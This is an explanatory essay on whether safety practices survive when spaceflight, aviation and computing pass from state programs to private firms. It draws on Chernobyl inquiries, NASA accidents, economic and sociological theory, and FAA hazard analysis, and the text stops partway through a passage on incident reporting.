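# How safety culture carries over when a technology moves from state programs to commercial firms

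## What safety culture is and what it means for it to carry over

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger. It shows in what people do when safety conflicts with schedule or cost. The idea began in nuclear power, and engineers, regulators and accident investigators now use it in most industries where one mistake can kill many people.

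Spaceflight, aviation and computing each developed largely under state direction, and each later passed in part to commercial firms. By then the state programs had built up safety practices, several of them after fatal accidents. Knowing which practices continued after the change, and why, is useful now because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) may also move between private and state hands.

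### A term coined after Chernobyl

The phrase "safety culture" first appears in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. On 26 April 1986, operators at the fourth unit of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of the reactor while running an electrical test during a planned shutdown, and it exploded. Four months later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting in Vienna, and its safety advisory group, INSAG, wrote up the findings in the report. INSAG believed that the operators had repeatedly broken rules, and it concluded that written procedures, however well reviewed, needed a "nuclear safety culture" to back them up.

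INSAG-1 did not define safety culture. Five years later, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, a serious hazard should get serious attention even when that reduces output. Managers should therefore tell staff plainly that safety overrides production and project schedules when they conflict, and should not tie rewards to output alone.

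Other definitions are looser. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several, including the Confederation of British Industry's "the way we do things around here", and concludes that no universal definition exists. The IAEA has since widened its definition from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general, as the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows.

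The term's origin matters here because every organisation involved at Chernobyl belonged to the state. INSAG-1 relied heavily on what Soviet experts told the Vienna meeting, and those experts mostly blamed the operators. INSAG revised that judgement in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule; running the reactor below 700 megawatts, for example, was not banned at the time. The control rods also had a design fault that could briefly raise the reactor's power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Engineers had discovered the fault at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. INSAG still criticised the operators harshly, chiefly because they changed the test conditions on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level. But it now found the deficient culture in design and regulation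 as well as in the control room, and judged that the regulator lacked the independence and strength to counter pressure for production.

So state ownership does not guarantee a good safety culture, and a firm that inherits a state program's habits may inherit bad ones. The concept itself is also a problem, because it started as an explanation of a disaster, and after almost any disaster one can say that the culture was poor. INSAG saw part of this problem. It expected managers who read its description to reply, "But this is what we do already", so the 1991 IAEA report includes signs that an outsider can check, such as whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether they report errors that had no apparent consequences, and how many repair orders are waiting.

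### Written practices and the habits behind them

INSAG-4 divides safety culture into a framework, which management sets up, and the response of staff who work within it. Much of the framework consists of documents, job descriptions and scheduled meetings, which a company can copy in a few months or a customer can write into a contract. The staff's response is harder to transfer. INSAG warned that good practices are not sufficient "if applied mechanically". Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, repeated the point in the foreword to *INSAG-15* (2002), writing that formal systems are essential and that winning the commitment of the workforce is equally important.

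Hard choices reveal an organization's safety habits. In his 2022 *Commercial Space Transportation Conference Keynote Speech*, Dickson, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, described one such choice from 1961. NASA had planned to launch Alan Shepard that March as the first human in space. An earlier flight with a chimpanzee aboard had produced some odd data, so NASA launched an empty capsule instead, despite heavy public pressure. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April, and Shepard followed three weeks later. NASA's engineers had given up the chance to launch the first human into space in order to run another test, about twenty-five years before the attitude behind that choice was named safety culture.

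Seven practices make the subject easier to trace, because each leaves records and each can pass from one owner to another.

- Independent engineering judgement: engineers who do not report to the manager responsible for cost and schedule hold power over safety decisions, an arrangement known as technical authority.
- Qualification testing: engineers test hardware across all the conditions it will meet in use, and not only the likely ones.
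- Written hazard analysis: engineers list what could hurt people, what controls each hazard, and how they will check that the control works.
- Formal readiness review: before a launch or other risky step, named people examine the evidence and sign that the system is ready.
- Incident reporting without blame: staff report mistakes and near misses, and managers do not punish them for honest errors.
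- Protected dissent: a person who objects on safety grounds can take the objection to a higher level without losing job or standing.
- Independent accident investigation: people from outside the organisation that had the accident establish its causes.

Most of these depend on a habit that can't be created by writing a document. Blame-free reporting is the clearest example. Dickson retold a launch technician's story about a power glitch in a rocket on the pad. A janitor admitted that he had unplugged a cable while cleaning and plugged it back in. His employer wanted to fire him, but the launch team insisted that he stay. The technician recalled that they would have replaced all the cables if the janitor hadn't told them. A reporting form would have been of little use if he had expected to be fired. INSAG saw a "delicate balance" in this, since managers must still discipline gross negligence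 without driving people to hide their errors.

The state programs did not have all seven practices from the start. In the early 1960s NASA treated safety as a natural result of good design, according to *The Space Safety Institute* (2020), a proposal by IAASS, an international space safety association, for a body to set standards and certify commercial spacecraft. In 1967 a fire in the pure-oxygen cabin of Apollo 1 killed three astronauts during a ground test. Other industries already knew the hazard well, but NASA had no program for identifying such hazards systematically, and the accident showed the need for hazard analysis throughout design and operation. Technical authority came later. Kennedy's *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight* (2018) lists it among the recommendations of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.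 The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the engineers who hold this authority directly and to give them no responsibility for schedule or cost. A firm that took its habits from NASA in 1965 would therefore have inherited quite different practices from one that hired NASA's engineers in 2010.

### Who owns the system, and who can refuse approval

Private companies have designed and built American spacecraft from the beginning, but Kennedy argues that how deeply the government's engineers involve themselves has varied. Dividing technologies into "public" and "private" is therefore too crude, and three arrangements cover most cases.

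Under contracted work, a firm builds or operates a system that the state owns and supervises, as with the shuttle. Under a purchased service, the firm owns and operates the system and the state buys its use. The standard example is NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which pays for seats to the International Space Station on vehicles such as SpaceX's Dragon and Boeing's Starliner. On the open market, a firm sells to private customers, with or without a safety regulator. Airlines have a strict regulator, while companies that sell spaceflights to private passengers have had almost no regulation for the safety of the people on board. Dickson said in 2022 that Congress had left much of the industry to regulate itself. IAASS explains that a 2004 law requires operators only to inform customers in writing of the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. By contrast, a vehicle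 that serves the space station must meet the station's safety requirements and obtain NASA's certification.

The state's power over the work differs across these arrangements, and Kennedy distinguishes insight from oversight. Insight means the customer understands what the firm is doing but has no authority to direct it. Oversight means responsibility together with "authority to direct and manage work". Regulators seldom manage work, so a slightly broader sense of oversight is more useful for comparing industries. In this sense, whoever has oversight checks the work itself and can withhold approval. A customer with only insight can watch and ask questions.

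Real programs mix the two. In Commercial Crew, the companies were responsible for design and testing, while NASA approved or rejected their evidence that they had met its requirements. At design reviews, NASA's engineers could only submit comments for the company to consider. Because a NASA-chaired board reviewed hazard reports, the engineers also used them to find designs that did not comply and to press for changes, though the reports came late in the design cycle. The engineers' endorsement before each flight covered crew safety but not mission success. It addressed hundreds of requirements, while the equivalent for Orion, a capsule that NASA was developing under closer supervision, addressed thousands.

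Kennedy worked on several of these programs and writes with the engineering teams' role in mind. The paper cites the launch failures of the late 1990s as a warning and argues for deep government involvement. The companies saw some of the government's requests as a burden, and Kennedy reports that they sometimes replied that the government did not need the data. A shorter list of requirements could mean that protections were lost or that unnecessary requirements were removed, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of requirements alone.

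### Four things that can happen to a practice

When control passes from the state to a firm, a safety practice can survive, meaning that people still follow it and it can still stop the work. It can survive only on paper, with documents and meetings that no longer change any decision. It can also disappear, or it can improve if the firm or its regulator makes it catch more dangers than the state's version did.

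A safety culture that survives only on paper is the hardest outcome to detect, and it can occur without a change of owner. INSAG found in the 1992 IAEA report that many of the requirements of a safety culture "seem to have existed in regulations" in the Soviet Union, but nobody enforced them. The authorities approved the Chernobyl reactor type although it failed many of the country's own design requirements. NASA held a formal flight readiness review for the space shuttle Challenger on 15 January 1986, thirteen days before the shuttle broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven. An audit that checked only whether the regulations and the review existed would have passed both programs. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes a better method from Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture, which is to look for conflicts between an organisation's stated values and what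 its people do, then ask what is driving the behaviour.

A firm may drop a NASA form but keep the thinking behind it, so a missing form doesn't prove that the practice is gone. Kennedy, who does not oppose documentation, suggests that government and company engineers could settle many questions by talking directly before anyone writes documents. He also accepts that programs should tailor requirements to their needs, provided they first ask why a requirement existed and how they will still meet its purpose. Those questions seem a fair way to tell whether a practice has changed form or disappeared.

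Improvement can only be judged against a baseline, which may be low. Observers can also easily credit a new owner with gains that came from better materials, more flights or a new regulator.

### Three industries, and AI in the other direction

The Soviet and American governments ran the first spaceflight programs, with private contractors building the American vehicles. Companies now own and operate many of the rockets and some of the crewed capsules. NASA is often one of several customers, while Russia and China still fly their crews in state programs.

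Aviation started with private inventors, but armed forces soon became its main customers and governments paid for much of the research. In the United States, the Army began regular airmail flights in 1918, the Post Office then took them over, and a 1925 law opened the routes to private carriers. Many other countries ran state airlines for decades before selling them. Today commercial airlines, some still state-owned, carry most air passengers, and government regulators certify the aircraft and license the crews.

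In computing, the state was more a sponsor and lead customer than an owner. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer finished in 1945, and the Defense Department funded the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, from the late 1960s. Firms were selling computers by the early 1950s and now supply nearly all hardware and software, including most of what governments use.

Frontier AI, by contrast, has developed mostly in private firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although public money supported much of the earlier academic research. A move to state-led development would reverse the usual direction, and the habits to carry over would be the firms'. Spaceflight offers a partial parallel. In February 2026 NASA's leadership ordered the agency to rebuild its in-house engineering and "reclaim technical autonomy" (NASA Watch, *NASA Announces A New Directive*, 2026), and NASA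 reports that it is bringing contractors into the civil service. But NASA is trying to recover skills it once had, while a state AI program would have much less of its own to recover.

### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on what happens to safety when control moves, and each has a weakness. Theory can give reasons to expect safety to change in one direction, but seldom by how much. Historians who trace a practice from one owner to the next can follow documents more easily than habits. Accident inquiries give the most detail on how people made decisions, but they start from a failure and leave out organisations that ran the same risk without an accident. Comparisons of firms are hard to interpret because companies differ in much besides their customer or regulator. In before-and-after cases, budgets, staff and technology often change along with control. Statistics on operators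 are limited because serious accidents are rare, and staff surveys record only what people are willing to tell the person asking.

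## What theory predicts about safety under state and private control

Economists and sociologists disagree about how much a move from state to private control affects a technology's safety. Economists look at who gains from a cheaper or better product and who has to approve it, and expect ownership to matter. Sociologists and safety engineers have mostly studied how competent people behave under pressure, and several of them expect ownership not to matter much.

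### A model of the gaps in contracts

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked, mainly with prisons in mind, when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a firm to do so. They argued that ownership would make no difference if a contract could specify everything the government wanted, because the government could write the same terms for an employee as for a firm. But real contracts have gaps, and whoever owns the facility decides what happens in them, a power economists call residual control.

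In their model, one manager runs the facility and chooses two kinds of effort. Effort e cuts costs by c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i raises quality, and β(i) is the value of the improvement minus the cost of making it. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit. Neither change breaches the contract, and although the manager and the government can both see the results, neither could prove them in court. For a rocket builder, e might mean shortening a test that the contract names but does not describe in detail, and i might mean finding a better way to detect a faulty valve.

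Society gains c(e) − b(e) + β(i) and pays e + i in effort. More effort is worthwhile until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of benefit. Writing c′ for the extra saving from a little more effort, and likewise for b′ and β′, the social best is

c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. Better quality earns nothing unless the government agrees to pay more for it, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split that gain equally. So the owner maximises c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i, which gives

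c′ = 1 and β′/2 = 1.

The damage b has dropped out, because the government bears it. The owner cuts costs too hard, and also puts too little into quality.

A public employee needs the government's approval for either change. The two sides therefore bargain over the net gain, c − b + β, and the damage counts. But the government could replace the employee and still use part of the idea. The share it would lose without the employee is λ, a number between 0 and 1, and the employee gets half of that share. The conditions become

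(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1.

With λ/2 at most one half, public employees do too little of everything. They seldom cut a corner and seldom invent anything.

The comparison between private and public control can go either way. For example, let c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The private owner sets c′ = 2/√e equal to 1, which gives e = 4 regardless of the damage b. The public employee's choice of e depends on b. If b = 3√e, the net gain from cost-cutting is only √e, and the condition 0.25 × 1/(2√e) = 1 gives e = 1/64, which is almost no cost-cutting.

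| Damage from cost-cutting | Control | Effort e | Effort i | Cost saved | Change in quality | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, b = 3√e | Social best | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | +6.5 | 4.25 |
| Heavy, b = 3√e | Private | 4 | 1 | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| Heavy, b = 3√e | Public | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +1.6 | 1.9 |
| Light, b = √e | Social best | 2.25 | 4 | 6 | +6.5 | 6.25 |
| Light, b = √e | Private | 4 | 1 | 8 | +2 | 5 |
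| Light, b = √e | Public | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.5 | +1.6 | 2.7 |

(Hart and colleagues assume that b rises at least in proportion to effort, which a square root does not. Because c − b still has diminishing returns, the conditions pick out the right choices anyway.)

The ranking flips because the private owner cuts costs equally hard whether the damage is light or heavy. This cost cutting is mostly useful when the damage is light, but it destroys more value than it creates when the damage is heavy, so an employee who makes little effort to cut costs does better. With these numbers, the two arrangements are about equal at b = 2.5√e.

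In the model, private ownership always costs less, but quality can be higher or lower. When cost cutting does little damage to quality, the private firm delivers better quality than the public employee because its improvements outweigh that damage. This doesn't necessarily mean better safety, because the model combines all aspects of quality into a single measure. A launch company that improved payload and punctuality could count as an improvement overall even if crew safety got worse.

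Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because a contract can state how a weapon must perform and because invention matters a great deal. They would keep the armed forces public, partly because a government can dismiss a general it suspects but would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private army. Spacecraft seem to share features of both cases. Tests can show whether an engine meets its required thrust, but no contract can specify how hard engineers should think about what might go wrong.

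Their prison evidence illustrates the difficulty. The American standards for accrediting prisons typically require a written manual without specifying what it should contain, so an operator may satisfy a contract based on them by producing a manual, without running the prison carefully. In a fifteen-month comparison of three Tennessee prisons, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the two state prisons. The state played down the figures because the prisons may have reported injuries differently. That objection is reasonable, since an operator that reports honestly can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Three prisons are also a very small sample.

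Applying the model also takes some interpretation. A purchased service is its clearest case of private control, while contracted work is closer to public control if the firm must in practice get approval for changes.

### Liability, regulators and hidden damage

Hart and colleagues leave out lawsuits, but they are easy to add to the example. A firm that had to pay for all the damage it caused would cut costs only as far as is best for society. In the heavy-damage case, this would raise total surplus under private control from 1 to 3.25, compared with 1.9 under public control. But firms seldom pay for all the damage. A small company can go bankrupt after one large accident and leave others to bear the rest.

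Reputation works best where customers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues find that private supply is best for society when customers can do this and many suppliers compete, because a firm that lets quality slip has to lower its price. They think this is plausible for schools but much less so for hospitals, where patients often can't tell whether someone has skimped on their care. Air passengers are probably more like patients, because they can judge the seat and the delay but learn about poor maintenance only after an accident, if at all.

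A footnote treats regulation as another incomplete contract. That description suits a rule book better than it suits an inspector who can ground a fleet on suspicion, because the inspector holds part of the residual control that the model gives entirely to the owner. A private firm under strong oversight might therefore behave more like the model's public employee, at least when it wants to cut spending on safety.

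Secrecy is harder to fit into the theory, which assumes that public employees hold back from cutting costs partly because the government can see the damage. If an engineer skips a check and nothing fails, the government may never find out, and its approval then protects nobody. The only remaining safeguard is that the employee has little interest in saving money. Firms can also hide things from the government that hires them. One company running an immigration detention centre in New Jersey told its guards not to share information with the government officials on site. It had also broken the contract's training requirements, and the government had done less than it could to enforce them.

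Hart and colleagues also assume that the harm from cost-cutting never exceeds the savings, which seems to me a more serious problem for safety than any of these omissions. They admit that failing to train prison guards might violate this assumption, but they set such cases aside. If skipping an inspection saves a few thousand dollars but causes the loss of a crewed spacecraft, the harm far exceeds the savings.

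Most of the analysis also assumes that the state shares society's goals. When the paper relaxes this assumption, corrupt politicians privatise too much, because they can extract larger bribes from a private owner, while politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs privatise too little. The paper does not cover an agency whose own managers badly want to meet a launch date, which is where the organisational theories start.

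### Drift toward the boundary

People usually have some freedom in how they do their work. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured that freedom as a space with three edges. The organisation fails financially beyond the first edge, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the system fails beyond the third. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures gradually move the work toward the third edge, where accidents happen.

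Safety can erode without anything going wrong, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. When one lapses, the others still hold, so nobody notices. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each made savings that looked sensible, without seeing what the others had done.

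In his account, safety culture campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue. He also doubted that wider safety margins would last, since people adapt and use them up. He preferred to show staff where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it.

On this theory, a transfer to a private firm harms safety if the firm faces stronger cost pressure or stops resisting it. A state program with a shrinking budget should also drift. Rasmussen lists Chernobyl beside Zeebrugge and the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough, and attributes all of them to cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment", a description that fits a Soviet power station poorly. Production targets may have created similar pressure there, but if any pressure counts, the theory becomes hard to refute. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces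 the drift, which shows that the idea is coherent but not how fast real organisations drift. A better test would track something measurable, such as overdue repairs or hours of testing, for years before and after a change of control.

### How engineers come to accept a known fault

Rasmussen explains the pressure better than he explains why trained engineers go along with it despite evidence of trouble. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying that question through NASA's decisions before the loss of Challenger. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct by an organisation that did not seek profit. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that actions the official inquiry had called rule violations had followed NASA's rules.

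She called this pattern the normalization of deviance. Engineers saw unexpected damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded the decision. When the next flight succeeded, that decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage, and later worse damage.

Vaughan gives three causes, which she thinks had to act together. Repeated decisions built up a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. Tight budgets and schedules made compromise between cost and safety an ordinary part of engineering. The organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though everyone knew about the damage. Engineers at the lowest level of the readiness review might argue all day over thick packs of charts, but the top level saw two pages and spent ten minutes on them. Outside safety inspectors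 mostly heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious.

State ownership gave little protection in the Challenger case. NASA had no shareholders, but it competed for money in Congress, and Vaughan argues that this created the same scarcity and competition that corporations face. She thinks new managers would not have helped much either, because the same decisions recurred as staff changed. In 1996 she warned that the causes remained, and in 2003 NASA lost Columbia. Her warning deserves some credit, but it gave no date, and an experimental vehicle that keeps flying may well fail again for other reasons. Roger Boisjoly, a contractor's engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch, objected that she made the engineers "sound like puppets". His objection matters because protecting dissent is worthwhile only if individuals can sometimes change the outcome.

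Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster at NASA can't show how common the normalisation of deviance is in organisations that avoid disaster. She has since studied air traffic control as a "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right (Vaughan, 2024). American controllers work for the FAA, so both of her main cases come from government agencies.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

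Some accidents may be impossible for any owner to prevent. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Perrow sorts systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in unforeseen ways. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can replace an absent one, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants, aircraft and space missions are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that small failures in them will occasionally combine and defeat every safeguard. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures combined to melt much of the reactor's core, though operators could have handled each one on its own.

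Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they are rare. Changing the owner would not remove them. The remedy is to simplify the system, loosen the links between its parts, or abandon it. Most accidents, however, are ordinary failures of a part or a person, and he expects ownership to affect those. He thinks privatisation and deregulation add to production pressure, which makes small failures more common. He also doubts that insurers will always restrain a careless firm. One reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by assessing risks, so it cut its inspectors and insured more dangerous properties.

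The high-reliability school is more hopeful. Its founders, a group at Berkeley, studied the Navy's aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control and a Californian power company. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) described how carriers landed aircraft day and night with few serious accidents, even though the pessimistic view appeared well grounded in experience and theory. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions the school considers important, including leaders who put safety first, backup channels, constant training, learning from near misses, and authority for the people closest to the danger.

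Tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the centre, while complexity calls for judgement on the spot. Perrow doubts that one organisation can do both, and this is his strongest reply to the high-reliability school. The studies of aircraft carriers suggest that some can. But none of the organisations the school first studied was an ordinary competitive firm. Two belonged to the state, and the third, a power company, was a regulated monopoly that could recover much of its spending from customers. The studies therefore offer little evidence on whether the same habits survive competition. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) go further in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and argue that the school's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

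The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because it should have favoured the optimists, with its military discipline, generous funding and record of no accidental nuclear detonations. But he found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral judge, training often failed and units drew the wrong lessons because they were protecting their own interests. Sagan later argued that backup devices can cause accidents.

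Because there were no catastrophes, optimists can argue that the safeguards held every time, and pessimists that the country was lucky. Which view is right depends on how near the close calls came to disaster. For comparing state and private ownership, the more useful finding may be that a state program without competitors or shareholders still had trouble learning from its mistakes, and that secrecy kept outsiders from knowing this for decades.

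### Habits that founders leave behind

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations tend to keep features of the period in which they began, a pattern later researchers called imprinting. Founders hire people who resemble them, those people train the next recruits, and early choices become procedures that people follow without question. In the 1990s James Baron, Michael Hannan and colleagues followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley and found that firms which changed their founders' approach to employment lost more staff afterwards. This suggests that changing early habits can harm a firm, but the study did not examine safety.

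If imprinting is strong, a launch company founded by NASA engineers should keep NASA's habits, including the bad ones, and a company founded by software engineers should test like a software company even when NASA is its customer. Vaughan, by contrast, expected new people in the same positions at NASA to make the same decisions, because the budget, schedule and structure would be the same. Both ideas can be partly true, since founders may also leave behind an early structure. But they predict different outcomes when experienced staff move to a firm with different incentives, or when a firm keeps its staff and changes its customer.

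### Predictions that evidence could tell apart

| Theory | What to expect when control passes from the state to a firm | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete contracts | Costs fall. Safety falls where contracts can't specify it and neither courts nor regulators make the firm pay for damage. | Firms with weak liability and weak oversight cut unspecified safety work no more than state operators do. |
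| Drift | Safety erodes gradually under whichever owner faces more cost or schedule pressure. | Testing and maintenance hold steady for years under strong pressure, with nobody pushing back. |
| Normalization of deviance | Little changes if the schedule and the reporting structure stay the same, even with new staff. | New managers in the same structure stop accepting a recurring fault. |
| Normal accidents | System accidents continue unless someone simplifies the design. Ordinary failures rise with competition. | Better management alone nearly eliminates system accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. |
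| High reliability | Safety holds if leaders keep paying for training, backups and learning from near misses. | Organisations that meet these conditions have as many serious close calls as similar ones that do not. |
| Imprinting | The firm keeps the habits of its founders and early staff long after its customer or regulator changes. | Firms with very different founders soon behave alike under the same customer or regulator. |

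## Aviation safety practices traced between the military, NASA and the airlines

The armed forces, NASA and the airlines have flown similar machines and hired many of the same people for decades. Enough records survive to trace four of their safety practices from origin to present use: formal hazard analysis, training in cockpit teamwork, confidential incident reporting and routine analysis of flight data. Accident investigation is a useful contrast because civil and military aviation still do it quite differently.

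### Hazard analysis, from missile silos to airliners

In the early 1960s the US Air Force kept 71 liquid-fueled Atlas F missiles in underground silos. Four blew up during tests within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but the missiles had no pilots. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. The Air Force and its contractors then developed system safety, the practice of looking for hazards across a whole system while engineers are still designing it.

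The Air Force needed to know the chance of an accidental launch of its next missile, the Minuteman. TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, traces fault tree analysis to that need. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method, and Boeing, a Minuteman contractor, adopted it. An engineer starts with the disaster and asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those things, until the branches end in failures with known rates. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of two independent failures if both must occur, and adds them if either is enough.

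The Department of Defense extended system safety to all the services with MIL-STD-882, issued on 15 July 1969. *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) replaced it, and a later revision, *MIL-STD-882E*, added techniques for software. Under the standard, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it, and that official may decide that a weapon is worth the risk.

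Civil regulators instead set a ceiling. Boeing began using fault trees on its airliners later in the 1960s, but the ceiling came from Britain. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to meet the certification rules, traces it to the British regulator's work on Concorde. The regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore allowed Concorde's systems one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so it assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

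10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion.

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and still uses it. The current limits are:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
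| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

An FAA example shows how the limits apply to a 2.5-hour flight on an aircraft with a working part, A, and a backup, L, where losing both would be catastrophic. A fails once in 10 million hours, so its chance of failing during the flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. L fails more often, at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody notices until mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. Near the end of that interval, the chance that L has already failed is 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The example includes six other catastrophic combinations of failures, and all seven together come to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit.

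The design still fails a rule the FAA added in 2024. Where one more failure would be catastrophic, the chance that a hidden failure is already present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Without this rule, an aircraft could fly for weeks with an undetected fault that left it one failure away from catastrophe. L's chance of a hidden failure is 4 in 1,000, and checking L every 250 hours would reduce it to the limit.

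In its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA admitted that its earlier rules, whose basic criteria dated from 1970, did not prevent it from certifying such an aircraft. The rules also did not require inspections for hidden failures, although manufacturers already specified them as industry practice. An advisory group had recommended consistent rules in 2010, and the European regulator adopted them in 2020.

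The evidence that this analysis works is mostly the good safety record of the aircraft certified under it. The FAA considers that record enough reason to keep the Concorde numbers. But engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades, and nobody has compared similar aircraft designed with and without the analysis. The assumption of 100 catastrophic hazards is just a convenience. If an airliner had 300, each could meet its limit while the total risk was three times what the British intended. The FAA also does not think it is feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, a gap that mattered in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

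### Teamwork in the cockpit

Crew resource management (CRM) trains pilots to share work and check each other's decisions. It teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen, a form of protected dissent that has to work within minutes.

The US military ran team training for flight crews in the 1950s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1995). In the 1970s Pan American started "crew concept training" after several crashes in the Pacific that investigators attributed to pilot error, and United and KLM started similar courses at about the same time. Meanwhile, NASA researchers reviewed jet accidents that occurred from 1968 to 1976 and found more than 60 in which a breakdown in crew teamwork played a significant part.

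A crash at Portland, Oregon, in December 1978 made the problem hard to ignore. A United crew circled for nearly an hour while trying to analyse a landing gear problem, until all four engines ran out of fuel. According to the trade magazine Professional Pilot, the captain had ignored several suggestions from the crew that fuel was running low. The aircraft had a functioning crew and fuel gauge, so better hazard analysis of its parts would probably not have prevented the crash.

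NASA brought researchers and airlines together for a workshop in 1979, and NASA psychologist John Lauber coined the name "cockpit resource management". Wikipedia's *Crew resource management* credits United with the first comprehensive airline program, in 1981. Sellards's *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir* dates USAir's program to 1979, so which airline was first depends on what counts as comprehensive. "Cockpit" later became "crew" as airlines included cabin staff and others.

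The military then took the training back in its new form. In 1986 NASA and the Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a second workshop. With NASA funding, the University of Texas began collecting data from airlines and some military units to compare crews before and after training. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) reported that civil and military aviation had programs at home and abroad by the end of the decade, but noted that people had kept asking whether the training was effective.

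The comparisons can show whether pilots' attitudes change after a course, or whether crews perform better in a simulator. Without a similar group of untrained crews, the comparisons can't rule out other causes, and crews may behave differently when an observer sits behind them.

It is much harder to establish whether CRM prevents crashes. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one fatal accident per million flights would expect five in ten years. If it had only two in the ten years after introducing CRM, the training would look like a great success. But even if the training did nothing, about one such airline in eight would have two or fewer by luck. The case for CRM therefore rests largely on accidents like Portland, where a crew member had the necessary information and the captain did not act on it.

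### Incident reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In *Safety through confidentiality*, from the pilots' association AOPA, Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, says United also alerted the FAA to its crews' confusion, but the agency did not know what to do with the information.

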